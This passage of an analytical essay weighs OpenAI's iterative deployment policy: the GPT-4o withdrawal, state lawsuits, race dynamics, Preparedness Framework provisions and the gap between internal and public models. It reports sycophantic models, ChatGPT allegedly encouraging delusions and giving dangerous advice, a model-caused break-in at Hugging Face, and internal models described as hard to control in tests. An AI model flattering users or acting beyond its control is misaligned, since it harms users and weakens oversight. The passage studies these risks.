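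OpenAI could not undo the July break-in at Hugging Face by stopping the model responsible. Fifteen states demanded transparency from the company over the break-in, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

Withdrawing a model can also be difficult when users are attached to it. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. This was a replacement rather than a rollback. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as saying that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much people valued some of the model's qualities.

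OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, six months after its first attempt. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that some had preferred its "conversational style and warmth". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated this share at about 100,000 people. Some were trying to recreate the model through OpenAI's API, and a psychologist told the reporter that the most attached users might grieve as they would for a friend.

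Users had accepted the April rollback much more easily, probably because the faulty update had been out for only a few days. The protests in August suggest that a model becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. An agreeable model may be especially hard to withdraw, because users may miss the same agreeableness that worries safety staff.

### Who bears the cost of the test?

Critics object that the faults OpenAI learns about through a release can harm the public. A fault in an ordinary canary release may make a user reload a page, whereas a ChatGPT user may receive dangerous advice without knowing that the company is still learning how the model behaves.

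State governments have taken a version of this complaint to court. Florida sued first, in June 2026, alleging that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o for only one week before its original release and that Altman had overruled safety staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. On October 14 the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main allegation is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that harmful products were safe. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of moving from one release to the next with too little safety testing, and cite the sycophancy of some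 models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

Oregon sued OpenAI in November for at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general told OPB that the suit arose from incidents around the country and that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted it (*Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026).

*‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the October suits by saying that no system can be perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. The company also said it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. In an earlier private suit over a 16-year-old's death, it denied that ChatGPT was the cause and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

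The incidents in the October suits may all date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that had stronger protections, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). That timing would fit OpenAI's account of learning from use and improving its product. But the states say the current version may be no safer, and Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

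The states also allege that the harms were foreseeable, which challenges OpenAI's reason for learning through release. If OpenAI could have foreseen a harm, it could have tested for it before release. The medical spam made with GPT-3 fits OpenAI's argument that nobody can predict every use of a new technology. The company said in 2025 that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, a change it could learn about only by watching real use. The evidence on sycophancy gives the states more support, because OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk before the April update and still had no release test for it.

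## Does early release give society time to adapt, or speed up a race?

When OpenAI releases a model early, people start adapting to it sooner, but rival developers also react sooner. OpenAI's claim that stepwise release gives society time to adapt holds only if the first effect is larger than the second.

### Calculating the time to adapt

The time to adapt is the interval between the public's first experience of a capability and the arrival of a dangerous one. Suppose an early release brings the first date forward by *a* years. If it also attracts money and competitors to the field, it may bring the second date forward by *d* years. Then

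new interval = old interval + *a* − *d*.

Society gains time if *a* is larger than *d* and loses time if it is smaller. The dates in this table are invented.

| Scenario | First public experience | Dangerous capability | Time to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early release | 2025 | 2035 | 10 years |
| Release two years sooner, danger one year sooner | 2023 | 2034 | 11 years |
| Release two years sooner, danger three years sooner | 2023 | 2032 | 9 years |

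Nobody can measure *a* or *d* directly, because both depend on what would have happened without the release. The interval also doesn't account for lost research time. In the favorable case, the public gains a year of experience, but the danger still arrives a year earlier than it would have. That leaves one less year for safety research that doesn't require public use.

### How a release could speed up a race

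Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies catastrophic risk from AI, raised this kind of objection before OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in reply to a draft Altman had sent him. He wrote that releasing weak systems would not smooth out the sudden changes he expected, and that the argument looked to him like a rationalization for building ever more capable ones. He added that developers could also learn by studying how their existing models work internally, and that safety researchers would still have many years of work if progress in capabilities stopped. Altman's draft said that gradual deployment would avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario, while the published essay says it would "minimize" such scenarios.

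Soares thought that early experience would be worth little and that the work behind each release brought the danger closer. He didn't explain in those comments how a release would affect other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz was more specific in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), arguing that ChatGPT's main effects were to serve as a "starting gun" for use of and spending on language models, bring OpenAI capital and attention, and help turn it into a product company. He argued that these effects had little to do with whether AI progress is continuous.

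A third criticism came from Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when she, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels wrote *Decoding Intentions* (2023) for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They studied costly signals, meaning statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to follow through. One of their cases was Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. In their view, Anthropic was showing that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release seemed to have caused.

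These critics describe several ways in which a release could speed up a race:

- A popular product proves that customers want the technology, so rivals build their own.
- Investors put more money into the field, which pays for larger models and more researchers.
- Rivals shorten their testing to avoid falling behind.
- Competitors learn from the product itself, for example by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.
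- Developers get used to releasing models as soon as they are ready.

Greater investment is the most direct way to make a dangerous capability arrive sooner. Shorter testing may not change when it arrives, but it leaves developers less prepared for it, an effect the calculation above does not include.

Mowshowitz nevertheless supported iterative deployment at the time, with proper precautions. He thought OpenAI's reasons were mainly commercial and that safety considerations happened to favor the same policy for now. In his view, the policy works only if a developer uses it partly to find out when to stop.

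### What the DALL·E 2 and ChatGPT releases show

Competition may have hurried OpenAI's expansion of DALL·E 2. Midjourney, a rival image generator, opened to the public in July 2022, about a week before OpenAI announced that it would invite a million people to use DALL·E 2. In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone could download. OpenAI ended the DALL·E 2 waiting list in late September.

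This order of events fits both a company responding to its rivals and OpenAI's explanation that its safety system had improved. Either way, the waiting list had lost much of its protective value by September, because people OpenAI turned away could make images elsewhere.

The evidence about ChatGPT is stronger because it concerns motive. Karen Hao, a journalist who has interviewed many OpenAI employees, reports that rumors of a chatbot at Anthropic led OpenAI's leaders to hurry the launch. If so, rivalry influenced a release that OpenAI presented as part of a safety policy. OpenAI could have had both motives, since an early launch would serve either.

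Hao's account also complicates the contrast in *Decoding Intentions*. If the rumors were about Claude, then Claude sped up a competitor's launch even though Anthropic had held it back, because OpenAI's leaders only had to believe that the chatbot existed. A developer that withholds a model may therefore still speed up a race unless it also keeps the model secret.

ChatGPT then put pressure on Google, which announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March. Google had already demonstrated LaMDA, the language model behind the first version of Bard, in 2021, so ChatGPT's effect on when Google released a chatbot is much clearer than its effect on what Google could build. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that Google also created a "green lane" to speed up internal product reviews, which is direct evidence of pressure on testing.

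The effect of early release on when dangerous AI arrives is harder to establish. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, and spending across the industry rose enormously over the following years. ChatGPT very probably contributed to this. But Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, and Google already had large research groups, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

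Later events show companies changing their plans because of rivals. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and moved resources from planned products into the response. Two months later Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when its safety measures fell behind its models. Its chief scientist argued that pausing alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

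This is good evidence of a race, but weaker evidence that iterative deployment caused it. Companies could also race with models they never release, as long as each has some idea of what the others are building.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's main reply, implied by Altman's case for a gradual transition, is that withholding models could make the change more sudden. If a company improves its models in private for three years and then releases them, the public encounters three years of progress at once. Withholding a model delays the public's first experience with it but may not delay the danger.

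This is a strong answer to anyone who wants developers to keep building but stop releasing. It is weaker against Soares, who wanted them to slow the building too, since a company that has stopped improving its models has no hidden progress to reveal. OpenAI partly accepted this in Altman's essay. It expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and said this might be important for society's sake even if it was not needed to solve the technical safety problems.

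OpenAI also replies that when people use AI, the public and regulators learn about it, so regulators can respond to actual harms instead of imagined ones. Altman adds in his essay that wide access leads to more and better research, spreads power and brings in ideas from more people.

The state lawsuits over ChatGPT support part of this reply, because attorneys general were responding to a product that millions of people had used. The lawsuits also show how slowly institutions can react. Florida was the first state to sue, about two years after GPT-4o's original release and four months after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT.

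Another reply is that rivals would have released similar systems anyway. OpenAI made a related argument in a cybersecurity action plan, saying that advanced capabilities "tend to diffuse quickly" as techniques spread and competitors adapt. It concluded that a few American companies were unlikely to keep the strongest hacking abilities to themselves for long, and argued for giving trusted defenders better tools.

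If this is right, OpenAI deserves less blame for speeding up a race and less credit for giving society time to adapt. Suppose, for illustration, that another company would have launched a chatbot like ChatGPT four months later. ChatGPT then gave the public four extra months of experience. But if it also started the investment boom four months earlier, the danger comes about four months sooner, and society has no more time to adapt. OpenAI can't consistently claim that releasing early had a large benefit while arguing that it made no difference to its rivals.

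### OpenAI's promise to change course

Altman's promise to "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment" depended on how the benefits of deployment compared with its downsides, such as empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race".

Altman didn't say how OpenAI would measure the balance, who would decide that it had shifted, or what the company would do next. Soares told him that this passage in the draft was too vague to understand. The published version differs only in its last three words, "around continuous deployment", which clarify which plans would change but not under what conditions.

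OpenAI has since changed its plans, though for other reasons. In August 2026 it paused some work on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the break-in at Hugging Face and Astra's possible hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman wrote that the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". That promise concerns models becoming dangerous faster than OpenAI can make them safe, whereas the promise about a race would apply even to a safe model if releasing it led others to be reckless.

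The August pause also tested whether rivals would follow OpenAI in being more cautious. Anthropic had said a few days earlier that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report. So OpenAI accepted the disadvantages of pausing without any assurance that its closest competitor would do the same.

Altman has since treated the race as a problem for all developers to solve together. At a staff meeting in September, he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) quotes him as accepting that a greater focus on safety would have downsides. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that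 month, after a series of safety incidents, and later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed this from TechCrunch.

On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards so that careful companies would not fall behind. They still supported competition, writing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they wanted to set limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human ability, and let developers raise them as safety improved. As 凤凰网 noted, they did not explain how anyone would enforce this.

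Anthropic had announced a few hours earlier that it was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both companies were therefore willing to accept some delay, but neither had committed to one that depended on the other.

### When a rival releases without safeguards

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to "adjust" its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

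The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a rival gives away instructions for an attack, OpenAI's refusal to provide them protects fewer people and still inconveniences legitimate users.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework singled out this provision. The conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly copying a careless competitor, but they don't prevent a gradual decline across the industry. If one company weakens its safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own somewhat less, and a third company could then cite OpenAI as its reason for doing the same. Each change might add little risk even if the combined increase were large. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

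Companies are more tempted to use such a provision as safeguards become more expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. A less careful rival could use that computing power for its models instead. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, but when it announced on September 1 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version, which includes the provision on rivals. OpenAI did not invoke that provision for Astra and strengthened its safeguards instead.

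### Do public releases still show what is coming?

Using public AI models can help people adapt only if those models resemble the ones that will soon affect them. That resemblance may be weakening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, many of whom described the internal models as difficult or impossible to control in tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

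The sources were anonymous, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But when the companies replied, neither denied the gap. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Some of the gap is ordinary, because a developer always has a model before its customers do and tests take time. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic staff used heavily for coding and other work but the company did not plan to release. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions.

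A fixed delay matters more when progress is faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so that lower is better. They found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Suppose that the public always receives a model six months after OpenAI's staff do. On this measure, the public would have been

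0.022 × 0.5 = 0.011

behind at the old rate, and is

0.156 × 0.5 = 0.078

behind at the new one. The six-month delay is an invented figure, and log-perplexity does not translate directly into what a model can do, but the same wait now conceals about seven times as much progress.

OpenAI's argument for gradual steps now counts against its own position, because the company reportedly has large private advances that the public has not experienced. It may be right to withhold these models, since releasing models it cannot control would be worse. But as it keeps improving them, the next public step may be getting larger. Internal models can also do harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* accounts for this danger by requiring safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

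Developers can show the public what a model can do without releasing it. DGI's *The Deferral Trap* describes how, in April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public, and gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defenses. In November, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

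OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures for a similar reason. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) accepted that they would show competitors where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He acknowledged that log-perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated the figures on its private code, so outsiders can't check them.

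Such disclosures may give competitors less to copy than a product would, but they can still reveal that a rival is ahead, which may have been enough to make OpenAI hurry ChatGPT's release. Legislators can also learn from them that progress has accelerated, but the disclosures give teachers, hospitals and small businesses no practice with the model itself.
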